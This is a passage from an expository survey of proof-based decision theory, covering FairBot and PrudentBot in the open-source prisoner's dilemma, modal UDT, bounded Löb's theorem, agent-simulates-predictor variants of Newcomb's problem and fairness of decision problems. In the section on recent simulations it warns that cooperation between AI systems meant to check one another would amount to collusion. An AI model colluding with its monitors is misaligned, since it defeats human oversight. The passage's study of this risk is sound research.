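FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare it to deciding whether to go out when you have a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse and didn't, so in a sense it cooperated, but nobody thinks a sick person should repay it by infecting their friends. If the sick person did care about the virus's welfare, the payoffs would have to include that concern, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

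PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. It cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, because it cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1, unlike PA, can prove that no such proof exists. PrudentBot passes for the same reason. Against either of them, PrudentBot then acts like FairBot, and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation. If both checks used PA, PrudentBot would fail its own test and defect against itself.

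Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent must consider how its opponent treats a third party if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose an agent bases its decision only on what is provable about the two players' actions in the present game, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. CooperateBot's cooperation is provable too, so the agent cannot distinguish the two opponents. PA therefore proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

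### Modal UDT against FairBot

That theorem covers modal UDT, which considers only its own action and the opponent's. When modal UDT uses its full list of payoffs and checks cooperation first, it defects against CooperateBot. PA therefore can't prove that modal UDT cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects.

Playing against FairBot is like facing the strict proof-searching predictor, with FairBot's cooperation in place of a full box, so modal UDT takes its default action. FairBot defects either way, so modal UDT gets 1 if its default is to defect and 0 if its default is to cooperate, in which case FairBot gets 3.

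PrudentBot treats this version of modal UDT just as FairBot does. Modal UDT cooperates with DefectBot only at stage 0, so PA+1 proves that it defects and it passes PrudentBot's second condition. The first condition is the same as FairBot's. The table gives the payoff to the agent in each row:

| Agent | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
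| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Modal UDT, default defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Modal UDT, default cooperate | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column. But like the one-sided agents in Newcomb's problem, it was designed for one game, and its check against DefectBot makes no sense in most other games.

Modal UDT does no better against an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that both players make the same choice. Like FairBot, this agent defects, and modal UDT again takes its default action.

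Choosing a cautious default doesn't make modal UDT unexploitable either. Consider an opponent that ignores modal UDT and cooperates if and only if PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. If PA is sound, this opponent always defects. On the chain of worlds, it cooperates only at stage 1:

| Stage | Modal UDT | Opponent | Payoff to modal UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | 0 |
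| 1 | defects | cooperates | 3 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1 |
| 3 and later | cooperates | defects | 0 |

PA can't prove that the opponent defects, so it can't prove what utility defecting would yield. It can prove that cooperating yields 0, and modal UDT acts on that proof by cooperating. An agent that searched for proofs of lower bounds on utility would defect here and get 1.

### Searches with a limit

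A real program can check proofs only up to some length k, and it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem still holds under this limit. Critch proved a version that does. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about programs with search limit k. In a simplified form, if the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Taking p(k) to be "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" shows that they cooperate once k is large enough. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either predicted the wrong result or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

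The theorem also covers agents with different code. Critch calls an agent *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever it can find a proof that its opponent cooperates, where the search limit is k plus an allowance G that grows with the length of the opponent's code. The allowance is needed because proofs about longer programs tend to be longer. Any two G-fair agents cooperate if G grows fast enough and both limits are above a threshold.

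The theorem doesn't give the threshold. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists finding it as an open problem. The question is how much longer the proof guaranteed by Löb's theorem can be than the proof it starts from. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how large a search two actual programs need. Levine also describes an alternative that avoids Löb's theorem. Each program simulates the other and responds to the result, but with a small probability it acts without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

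### Recent results on programs that read each other's code

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) gives a version of this theory for limited searches, checked by the proof assistant Lean. Critch had assumed that the work needed to verify a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for the bounded form of Löb's theorem.

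They also give a short solution to a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. The question is what happens when FairBot with a limited search meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects.

1. Take any proof about the two programs and exchange "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, the result is a valid proof of the same length.
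2. The exchange also turns each program into the other. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions.
3. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, because that would require a proof of something false.
4. So FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates, whatever the search limit.

The chain of worlds gives the same answer for unlimited searches. At stage 0, FairBot cooperates and the mirror image defects. From stage 1 on, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates.

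Another agent from the 2022 paper defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If the agent proves that it will defect, this statement follows trivially, because "if I cooperate" is false. A proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem it does. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that, with a large enough limit, the agent defects against everyone, even CooperateBot, with which Critch, Dennis and Russell expected it to cooperate. The same problem makes an agent without the chicken rule take $5 instead of $10.

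PrudentBot is harder to reproduce with a limited search. To cooperate with FairBot, it must prove that FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail. The original PrudentBot proves this in PA+1. Moving to a stronger system doesn't help a program with a limited search in the same way, so Duclaux and colleagues have it run both checks with the same limit k. Whether the proof fits within k depends on how many symbols the system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of length up to about k ends in a contradiction. Nobody knows that number. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot if the proof fits, and defects against both otherwise.

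The paper also examines which programs would spread if successful ones were copied. Its simulations started from random mixtures of eight programs, including FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot was the only survivor in some populations, but in most it survived alongside CooperateBot and a program that copies how its opponent treats CooperateBot. The result depends on the choice of programs, since 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation when two more programs were added.

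When programs had only partial information about their opponents, cooperation appeared abruptly as that information increased. Duclaux and colleagues measured information on a scale from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it is told exactly which program it faces. They also varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. At a required confidence of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at an information level of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full information. The researchers see these results partly as a warning, because cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check each other would be collusion.

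### Unequal payoffs

The theory's developers never expected their methods to cover all games between different agents. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev declined to claim a good solution for non-symmetric games. In another comment there, someone involved in the work called the symmetric case trivial, non-identical algorithms "moderately difficult" and non-identical payoffs "very difficult", with "no foothold at all". The commenter also observed that cooperation through Löb's theorem works only because the agents favor one outcome in advance. FairBot and its mirror image support this, since a pair of either kind ends up at the outcome its members try to prove.

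Nisan also left open how his agent would do in a prisoner's dilemma with asymmetric payoffs. Unequal amounts alone don't stop modal UDT from cooperating, because its formula depends on the order of the payoffs, not their size. If one player's payoffs are $3, $2, $1 and $0 and the other's are a thousand times larger, both agents have the same formula, so they provably act alike and cooperate.

Acting alike can be a handicap when the players want different outcomes and neither outcome is the obvious one to aim for. Suppose two agents with the same rules meet at a narrow door, and each can go or wait. If exactly one goes, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get 0. By the fixed point theorem, two modal UDT agents with the same rules provably make the same choice, so both get 0. To do better, they would have to differ in some way.

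Barasz and colleagues note that agents like FairBot and PrudentBot can be defined for other finite games, but that this only turns each game into a problem of coordination or bargaining. Several outcomes may be better for both players than the one they would reach without cooperating, and Löb's theorem doesn't determine which of these they reach. With three players, even dividing a fixed prize by majority agreement is an open problem.

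An agent can also bargain badly because it predicts its opponent too well. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's game, in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can simulate them completely, so they write 9, and the agent works out that its best reply is 1.

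## When predictor and agent differ in power

In the number game, the agent gets the smaller share because it can work out what the human wrote. Gary Drescher found the same difficulty in a version of Newcomb's problem called *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute, rather than running the agent's code. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

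The agent simulates the predictor and learns her prediction. The prediction then has a probability of 1 whichever action the agent considers, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000. The predictor can foresee, without any detailed calculation, that the agent will simulate her and take both boxes whatever it finds, so she leaves box B empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000. It would have done better with a decision procedure that she could foresee would one-box.

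### Stronger axioms and longer searches

Drescher's agent and predictor are each stronger in a different way. The agent can compute for longer, so it can simulate the predictor to find out what she does. The predictor understands the agent better in general terms. In a formal version, this means she has stronger axioms and can use them to prove that whatever the agent proves is true.

Stronger axioms make little difference on their own. Suppose the agent and the predictor both have provability oracles, as in the version with a predictor of equal strength, but the agent uses PA and the predictor uses PA+2. The agent is modal UDT with one-boxing first and the usual four outcomes, and the predictor fills the box only if she finds a proof that it one-boxes. The chain of worlds gives:

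| Stage | First test to succeed | Action | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one-boxes | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 and 2 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 3 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | two-boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 4 | one-boxing yields $1,000,000 | one-boxes | empty | $0 |
| 5 and later | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

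The predictor's extra axioms keep the box full for one more stage than when both use PA, and the agent two-boxes at that stage too. The outcome doesn't change, and it is the same for any j and k when the agent uses PA+j and the predictor uses PA+k.

### A lemma about programs that halt

Patrick LaVictoire introduced the other kind of power by limiting one of the two searches. One side searches all proofs in PA. The other searches only proofs of length at most N, but in the set theory ZFC, which proves everything PA proves and also proves that PA is sound. The ZFC side therefore has the stronger axioms, while the PA side can search long enough to trace every step the ZFC side takes.

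LaVictoire worked out who wins in each role. Both results rest on the same lemma. Let B be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that B halts. Then ZFC also has a short proof of the statement

B() = 1 if and only if PA proves B() = 1.

1. ZFC proves that PA is sound. It therefore proves "if PA proves B() = 1, then B() = 1".
2. B halts, so if it returns 1, PA can prove this by tracing the run. ZFC proves this general fact about PA without tracing the run itself.

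By Löb's theorem, PA can't take the first step on its own behalf unless it already proves B() = 1.

"Short" here means a length that grows roughly like log N. Searching through every proof of length up to N takes enormously long, but it is easy to prove that the search eventually stops. That proof has to include N, which takes about log N digits to write. When N is large, a proof of that length is well under the limit of N.

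### Agent trusts predictor

In the first case, the agent uses ZFC with the limit N, and the predictor uses PA without a limit. The predictor again fills box B only if she finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent runs modal UDT's search over the usual four outcomes, with two-boxing as its default.

1. The agent's search has a limit, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does, and hence that box B is full if and only if the agent one-boxes.
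2. ZFC therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000. For large enough N, both proofs are within the agent's limit.
3. Suppose the agent found a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. It would take that action. ZFC could prove this by tracing the run, and so would prove that U returns 1,001,000. By step 2, ZFC also proves that U never returns that amount. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof. The same argument rules out a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000,000.
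4. The first proof the agent finds is therefore that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it one-boxes. Since the agent halts, PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

The agent gets $1,000,000. It can't check the prediction by following the predictor's search, because her proof may have to trace the agent's entire run, which is far longer than any proof the agent examines. The agent relies instead on a general argument that she is right, which is why this case is called *agent trusts predictor*. For a program that halts, an unlimited search in PA gives the same answer as running the program, so the problem becomes much like Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent.

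### Agent simulates predictor

If the roles are exchanged, the predictor searches ZFC proofs of length at most N, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The predictor is now certain to halt, so the lemma applies to her. Either ZFC and PA both prove that she fills the box or neither does, and the same holds for leaving it empty.

1. Suppose she fills the box. PA then proves that it is full, and so that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent acts on a proof of that amount. The proof can't be about one-boxing, because the agent would then one-box and get only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. The agent two-boxes.
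2. Suppose she leaves the box empty. PA then proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. To one-box instead, the agent would need a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000 or more. Acting on that proof would pay $0, so again PA would have proved something false. The agent two-boxes.
3. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so ZFC can carry out steps 1 and 2. It therefore proves that the agent two-boxes. The proof is short because it doesn't work out whether the box is full.
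4. For large enough N, the predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A program that just returns 1 would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor, because there is a short ZFC proof that it returns 1.

### The same results without a length limit

A version based on an idea from Jessica Taylor doesn't need N. Its stronger searcher uses PA+Π₁, which is PA with every true Π₁ statement as an extra axiom. A Π₁ statement has the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a finite calculation determines whether φ(n) is true for any given n. The consistency of PA is one example, since it means that for every number n, n doesn't encode a PA proof of a contradiction. No program can list all the true Π₁ statements, so searching for proofs in PA+Π₁ requires a *second-level oracle*, which is more powerful than a provability oracle for PA or ZFC.

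The other side has an ordinary oracle for ZFC. Its action depends on which statements ZFC proves, and PA+Π₁ can settle whether ZFC proves a given statement. If ZFC does, PA+Π₁ can check the proof. If it doesn't, then "no number encodes a ZFC proof of this statement" is a true Π₁ statement and therefore an axiom of PA+Π₁. ZFC also proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. So ZFC proves this equivalence: the side with the ordinary oracle acts in a given way if and only if PA+Π₁ proves that it does.

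This replaces the earlier lemma, and both arguments then work as before. An agent that uses ZFC gets the million from a predictor that uses PA+Π₁. If the agent uses PA+Π₁ and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

### A predictor that runs out of time

In the *limited predictor problem*, the predictor does run the agent's code, but only for N steps. If the agent hasn't answered by then, she assumes that it will two-box:

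```
def U():
    box_a = 1000
    run A for at most N steps
    box_b = 1000000 if A returned 1 in that time else 0
    return box_b if A() == 1 else box_a + box_b
```

The oracle agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gets the million if N is high enough and the predictor can also run the agent's oracle calls. The agent leaves the hard computation to the oracle, which answers each question in one step, so the agent's own running time is short and its formal system can prove an upper bound on it. If N is above that bound, the system proves that the prediction will match the choice, and the agent one-boxes for the same reason as in the original problem.

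An ordinary program that tries every proof in order of length usually fails. This happens when N is *algorithmically random*, meaning that no description of N is much shorter than its binary digits. Most large numbers are algorithmically random because there are too few short descriptions to cover them.

1. The code of U has to contain N, so it is at least about log₂ N bits long.
2. A proof about U has to quote U, so it is longer still.
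3. Before reaching such a proof, the agent must go through all the shorter strings, and there are already about N strings of log₂ N bits.
4. The search therefore takes more than N steps. The predictor stops waiting and leaves the box empty.

For example, a number near one million has 20 binary digits, and there are about a million strings of 20 bits. Giving the predictor a larger N doesn't help, since doubling N makes the proof one bit longer and the search twice as long.

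The agent can succeed if N is huge but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. The proof it needs can then be short compared with N. But the agent must also take its own running time into account, because its choice affects the prediction only if it finishes in time. An algorithm that does this extends one from *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which has three steps:

1. Search for proofs of "A() = a implies U() = u" until there is at least one for each action a.
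2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search for proofs of "A() ≠ a" that are shorter than f(L), where f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L. On finding one, take action a.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the best payoff found in step 1.

Step 2 is a chicken rule with a length limit. Like the original rule, it excludes spurious payoffs, but only if f grows fast enough for the search to find the contradiction between a spurious payoff and the correct one.

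The version for the limited predictor also uses a function g(L), which bounds the agent's running time. This version gets the million whenever N is greater than g(L), where L is now the length of the intended proof that the predictor is right. If f(L) is 10^L, g is doubly exponential, so the code of U has to define N with three levels of exponents or something more compact.

A program of this kind controls its running time as well as the value it returns. It could work out how its payoff depends on both, then choose both, even if that meant deliberately wasting time. The limited predictor problem is simpler because being slow never helps.

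### Predictions that PA+100 can't make

One might expect a predictor whose axioms are much stronger than the agent's to at least predict the agent correctly. *Escalating* modal UDT uses PA+n for its nth search, so each search can use the assumption that the systems in earlier searches are consistent. LaVictoire conjectured that if the predictor uses PA+m, with m greater than the number of searches, it always predicts this agent's action, and the agent takes the action that would be best given a correct prediction.

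In *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, Taylor disproved both parts with two small worlds. The agent chooses between actions a and b, and b always pays 5:

```
def U1():
    if A() == b: return 5
    return 10 if PA+100 proves "A() == b" else 0

def U2():
    if A() == b: return 5
    return 0 if PA+100 proves "A() == b" else 10
```

In U1, the agent first looks for a proof that a yields 10. If it found one, it would take a, and the proof would then be correct only if PA+100 had falsely proved that the agent takes b. Sound axioms rule this out. The best outcome the agent finds a proof for is 5, from taking b, so it takes b.

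PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes b. If PA+100 were inconsistent, PA could prove this by displaying the contradiction. PA could then prove that PA+100 proves everything, including "A() == b", and that taking a yields 10. The agent would find that proof and take a. So to prove that the agent takes b, PA+100 would have to prove its own consistency. On the chain of worlds, the agent takes a up to stage 101 and b from stage 102 on, so PA+102 can predict it. But if we replace 100 with 102 in the code of U1, PA+102 can't predict the agent either.

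In U2, the prediction is correct, but the agent gets only 5, while a program that always chooses a gets 10. A proof that choosing a yields 10 would have to show that PA+100 doesn't prove "A() == b", and therefore that PA+100 is consistent. None of the agent's searches uses a system strong enough to prove that, so the agent chooses b, as PA+100 proves it will.

Taylor proposes giving the predictor all true statements of a suitable logical form, as in PA+Π₁, instead of a longer list of consistency axioms. That would deal with wrong predictions like the one in U1, but it wouldn't guarantee the agent a good payoff, because the agent itself can still simulate too much or prove too little.

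### Nine dollars for the weaker player

In the number game, where both players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10, the human can write 9 without knowing in detail how the agent works. The human only needs to have heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that this gives the human something like a first-mover advantage, although neither player sees the other's number.

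They credit the game to Slepnev. A commenter on Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2019) couldn't find the game in the cited post and believed they had invented it themselves. The commenter also thought Drescher's problem distilled this game, much as Newcomb's problem distills the prisoner's dilemma.

The agent reads the human's number from the source code of U and can then prove that writing 1 yields $1 and that writing anything higher yields nothing, so it writes 1. If the human had written 5, the agent would have written 5.

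One reader asked why an updateless agent wouldn't consider, when choosing its policy, that people have less reason to write 9 against an agent that always writes 5. But the agent derives the 9 from U, just as it derives a digit of π when the coin in counterfactual mugging is mathematical, rather than receiving it as an observation that it could set aside. Searching over policies therefore makes no difference, because the agent can prove that the policy of writing 5 yields $0. Most people working on these agents want them to reason as the reader suggested, but nobody has turned that reasoning into a general algorithm.

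### Whether two-boxing is a mistake

The agent that simulates its predictor can defend two-boxing. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, so PA can't rule out that the predictor will find a proof that the agent one-boxes even if the agent two-boxes. The agent then has no reason to expect the prediction to follow its choice. It can also work out that the box is empty, so two-boxing is the only way to get anything.

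The difficulty with this defence is that PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 but doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. If PA had too little information about the predictor, one would expect it to prove neither statement. If the proof were spurious in the usual way, PA would prove both. The $0 statement is true because the predictor proved that the agent would two-box and so left the box empty.

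The chicken rule can't prevent this, because it keeps PA from proving what the agent does, but PA can still prove what the predictor does by tracing her computation.

Giving the agent the missing axiom wouldn't help either. If its axioms are sound and include the consistency of ZFC, and it can still trace the predictor's whole search, then it would respond to a full box by proving that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and taking both boxes. A sound predictor therefore never finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, so she leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. This weakens the defence considerably, because the agent loses the million by being able to compute the prediction before choosing, not by distrusting ZFC.

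The predictor's stronger axioms mainly keep her from filling the box for an agent that two-boxes. Suppose she used only PA, as the agent does, and filled the box unless she proved that the agent two-boxes. An agent that tried one-boxing first would then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. With ZFC, she can prove that this agent two-boxes, so she leaves the box empty.

An agent that knows the box is empty gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind, so any criticism of it for taking both boxes has to be about its decision procedure, as in transparent Newcomb. Someone suggested that an updateless agent should one-box even when it can see through the box, for the same reason that it pays Omega in counterfactual mugging. Someone replied that this agent can't find a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to predict one-boxing. To prove that, it would need to know that it will decide after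 using only a small part of its computing power, and nothing in its algorithm makes it stop thinking.

### Whether the problem is fair

Leong's question starts from the usual defence of Newcomb's problem. No agent can do well on every problem, since some problems, for example, reward only agents designed to choose the alphabetically first option. Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. This no longer seems true when the agent simulates the predictor, because the predictor can predict only agents simple enough for her to reason about.

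A problem is fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. This problem is unfair by that definition. A program that returns 1 immediately gets the million, but one that returns 1 only after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow gets an empty box, unless the predictor can prove the result in a shorter way. The version in which the agent trusts the predictor is fair for programs that halt, because PA can prove what any such program returns.

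One participant in the discussion had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory: single-player games with a tree of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem didn't translate into any of them. The participant hadn't found a fair class for programs without oracles, and left open whether someone else could.

Others objected to using such definitions to dismiss the problem. The commenter with the number game considered a problem fair if it captures something about a real one, and bargaining with a better-informed opponent certainly happens. Leong replied that real life can be unfair, and suspected that an agent could do well on problems like this only by doing badly on others. The commenter answered that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the method that suits that problem.

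A predictor with limited power must also foresee the result of this first step, in which the agent sorts its problems, so the agent has to sort them in a way she can follow. If the sorting takes a long calculation, she is no better off than before.

Another reply in the same discussion describes a sense in which the problem is fair after all. Suppose the agent and the predictor play it many times with growing computing power, and both know what happened in earlier rounds. If the agent consistently follows a policy, the predictor eventually learns it from experience instead of from a proof, whatever the source code looks like, so only the policy matters. This depends on the agent caring about later rounds. If it expects no more such problems, it gains nothing from being predictable in this one, and a predictor with access to its code can take that into account.

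### Deciding before the prediction is known

The proposed repairs all have the agent settle on an action or a policy before it can calculate the prediction. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) suggests a version of the chicken rule directed at the predictor. The predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if she finds no proof. The agent first runs its own proof search for M steps, and takes both boxes if this search proves that the predictor predicts one-boxing.

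A sound predictor never predicts one-boxing for an agent that two-boxes, so the agent can't prove within M steps that the predictor predicts one-boxing. It might still prove "if I one-box, the predictor predicts one-boxing", which is all it needs. M is small compared with what the agent could compute, so the agent decides early and the predictor has a chance to follow its reasoning. Nesov left open the problem of formalising this and proving that the agent gets the million.

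In the comments on the post, Wei Dai pointed out that a proof of the prediction always exists, because the agent can trace the predictor's run. Nesov replied that the agent would have decided before it reached that proof. Dai also asked how the agent could know which parts of the world are opponents whose actions it should keep unpredictable. Nesov tentatively suggested treating all sorts of facts this way. He thought that controlling an event might mean being able to predict it given each possible choice, but not outright.

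Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) takes a different approach, using *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with more computing time. The agent runs an inductor briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the inductor's later results. At that point the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, but it can expect the prediction to depend on the policy.

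If the predictor has time to simulate this early choice, the best policy is to one-box predictably. If she fills the box whenever she thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 95%. The difference between stronger axioms and longer computation disappears here, because an inductor with enough computing power learns to trust stronger proof systems. An agent using the same method also pays Omega when the coin is a digit of π, if the digit is too hard to calculate at the early stage.

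Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too early, its probabilities are unreliable. If it chooses too late, it already knows the prediction and two-boxes. Demski has no principled way to find the right moment.

Deciding early is even harder if the task requires a long calculation. Suppose the agent has to output a complete simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. It would have to split its output into parts, choose the boxes while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and leave the simulation to a separate subroutine. It would also need a way to decide how to split the output and how much computing time to spend on each part.

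## Problems designed to defeat a given agent

When an agent simulates its predictor, its payoff depends on how it decides as well as on what it does. A problem is fair if only the action matters. A LessWrong user called drnickbone argued that no agent does best even on every fair problem, because for any given agent one can design a fair problem on which a simpler rival does better. Benja Fallenstein turned this argument into a theorem of provability logic.

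### Fairness as a formula

In a problem with two actions and two outcomes, let a mean "the agent takes the first action", and let P(a) be the world's formula for "the better outcome results". The problem is *provably fair*, or provably extensional, if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In words, the condition is that agents a and b get the same outcome if they act alike. Problems with more actions and outcomes need more letters and formulas, but the condition has the same form.

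A world that depends only on the agent's actual action always meets this condition. Its formula contains a only outside modal boxes, so replacing a with a statement that has the same truth value can't change the outcome. The condition is then a law of propositional logic, and GL proves all such laws. For example, when the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent, the formula for "box B is full" is a.

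When the predictor searches for proofs, that formula is □a. GL doesn't prove (a ↔ b) → (□a ↔ □b), because a and b can both be true when PA proves only one of them.

### Rewarding agents that act differently

In one of drnickbone's examples, a variant of Newcomb's problem, Omega says that before the agent arrived, it simulated an agent that follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) on this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent one-boxed, and left it empty otherwise. A TDT agent reasons that it will do whatever the simulated agent did, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A causal theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The simulated agent is the same no matter who is choosing, so the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

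Fallenstein's "evil" problem removes the boxes. The world works out what a chosen decision theory would do in this very problem. It gives the second-best outcome to agents that do the same and the best outcome to agents that do anything else. With payoffs of $5 and $10, the program is:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A() == B() else 10
```

Here B is the chosen theory's answer to the problem. The fixed point theorem shows that B is well defined, even though the definition looks circular because the problem contains B.

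1. Start with a world that has two open slots. F(a, b) describes a world that pays $5 if a and b are the same action and $10 if they differ.
2. Let T be the formula for the chosen decision theory. Given a description of a world, T specifies an action. A proof-based agent can't run its world, so T mentions the world only inside boxes.
3. B has to be what T does when B itself fills both slots, which gives the equation B ↔ T(F(B, B)). Every B on the right is inside a box, so by the fixed point theorem the equation has a solution, and all solutions are provably equivalent.
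4. Put this B in the second slot and leave the first slot for the actual agent. The finished problem is P(a) = F(a, B).

Suppose the actual agent also follows T. Its action A satisfies A ↔ T(F(A, B)). B satisfies the same equation, so PA proves that A and B are the same action, and the agent gets $5. A program that always takes some other action gets $10.

The letter a appears in P(a) only outside boxes, so the problem is provably fair. The construction works for every decision theory that provability logic can describe in this way, as long as there are at least two actions and two outcomes. So no such theory is best on every fair problem.

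### Modal UDT in its own evil problem

Suppose the two actions are going left and going right, and the chosen theory is modal UDT with $10 and $5 on its list and left first. Let p be "the agent goes left". PA proves that A and B act alike, so it also proves that this agent never gets $10. The $10 therefore plays the part of the impossible $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, and the formula is again p ↔ □¬p ∨ ¬□p. The chain of worlds gives:

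| Stage | Modal UDT, and therefore B | Payoff to modal UDT | Payoff to a program that always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | $5 | $10 |
| 1 | right | $5 | $5 |
| 2 and later | left | $5 | $10 |

Modal UDT goes left and gets $5, while the program that always goes right gets $10. That program is not a better decision theory in general, because it does worse in the evil problem built for it. In that problem, B always goes right, so the program gets $5 and any agent that goes left gets $10.

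### What the winner knows

Some readers of drnickbone's post thought these problems only seemed fair. One compared them to a world that pays agents for following a named theory. This reader imagined "TDT-prime", an agent identical to TDT except that Omega doesn't recognize it as a duplicate, and expected it to take both boxes and win. Another reader answered that the outcome depends on whether TDT-prime can work out that it acts like the simulated agent, not on what Omega recognizes. If it can, it one-boxes and gets the same payoff as TDT.

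Choosing at random doesn't help in general either. In drnickbone's second example, Omega simulates a TDT agent many times and puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes that agent is least likely to choose. If there is a tie, Omega uses the lowest-numbered of the tied boxes. The TDT agent's best policy is to choose each box with equal probability, which wins 10% of the time. Any other agent that can work this out takes box 1 and wins every time.

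A commenter on Fallenstein's proof gave a more persuasive defense of the losing agent. To choose well, the winner has to work out what the loser will do, so it has to think for strictly longer than the loser, and it's no surprise that it does better. The commenter added that the loser can do equally well if it is told what the winner decides. The winner's advantage is then only that it knows something the loser couldn't compute, not that it is wiser.

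The example with left and right confirms this. If B stays the same but the actual agent is given the true axiom "B goes left", the agent can prove that going right yields $10. It can't prove that going left yields $10, because it would then go left and get $5, and it would have proved something false from its axioms. So it goes right and gets $10.

The program that always goes right doesn't compute anything, so its programmer either had the extra knowledge or was just lucky. The defense is also limited, because no single piece of extra knowledge protects an agent from all such problems. Once modal UDT has the new axiom, it is a different agent from the one that B represents, and someone could build a new evil problem around it.

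Fallenstein also proved that for every provably fair problem that provability logic can describe, adding certain true axioms to PA makes modal UDT optimal, meaning that it gets the best outcome any agent could get on that problem. A list of the outcomes that the actions really lead to is enough. This is compatible with the existence of evil problems because the added axioms depend on the problem, whereas an evil problem is designed after the agent's axioms are fixed. The result is a modal version of one that Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had proved for agents that search only proofs of limited length.

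### A troll under the bridge

Modal UDT does worse than another agent on its evil problem, but it couldn't have done better by going right, because B would then have gone right too. Sam Eisenstat found a more troubling example, in which the agent seems to be wrong about its own options. Abram Demski presents it as a story in *Troll Bridge*.

An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will destroy the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also stay off the bridge and take a worse route through the stream. In the basic version, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

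```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        return -10 if PA is inconsistent else 10
    return 0
```

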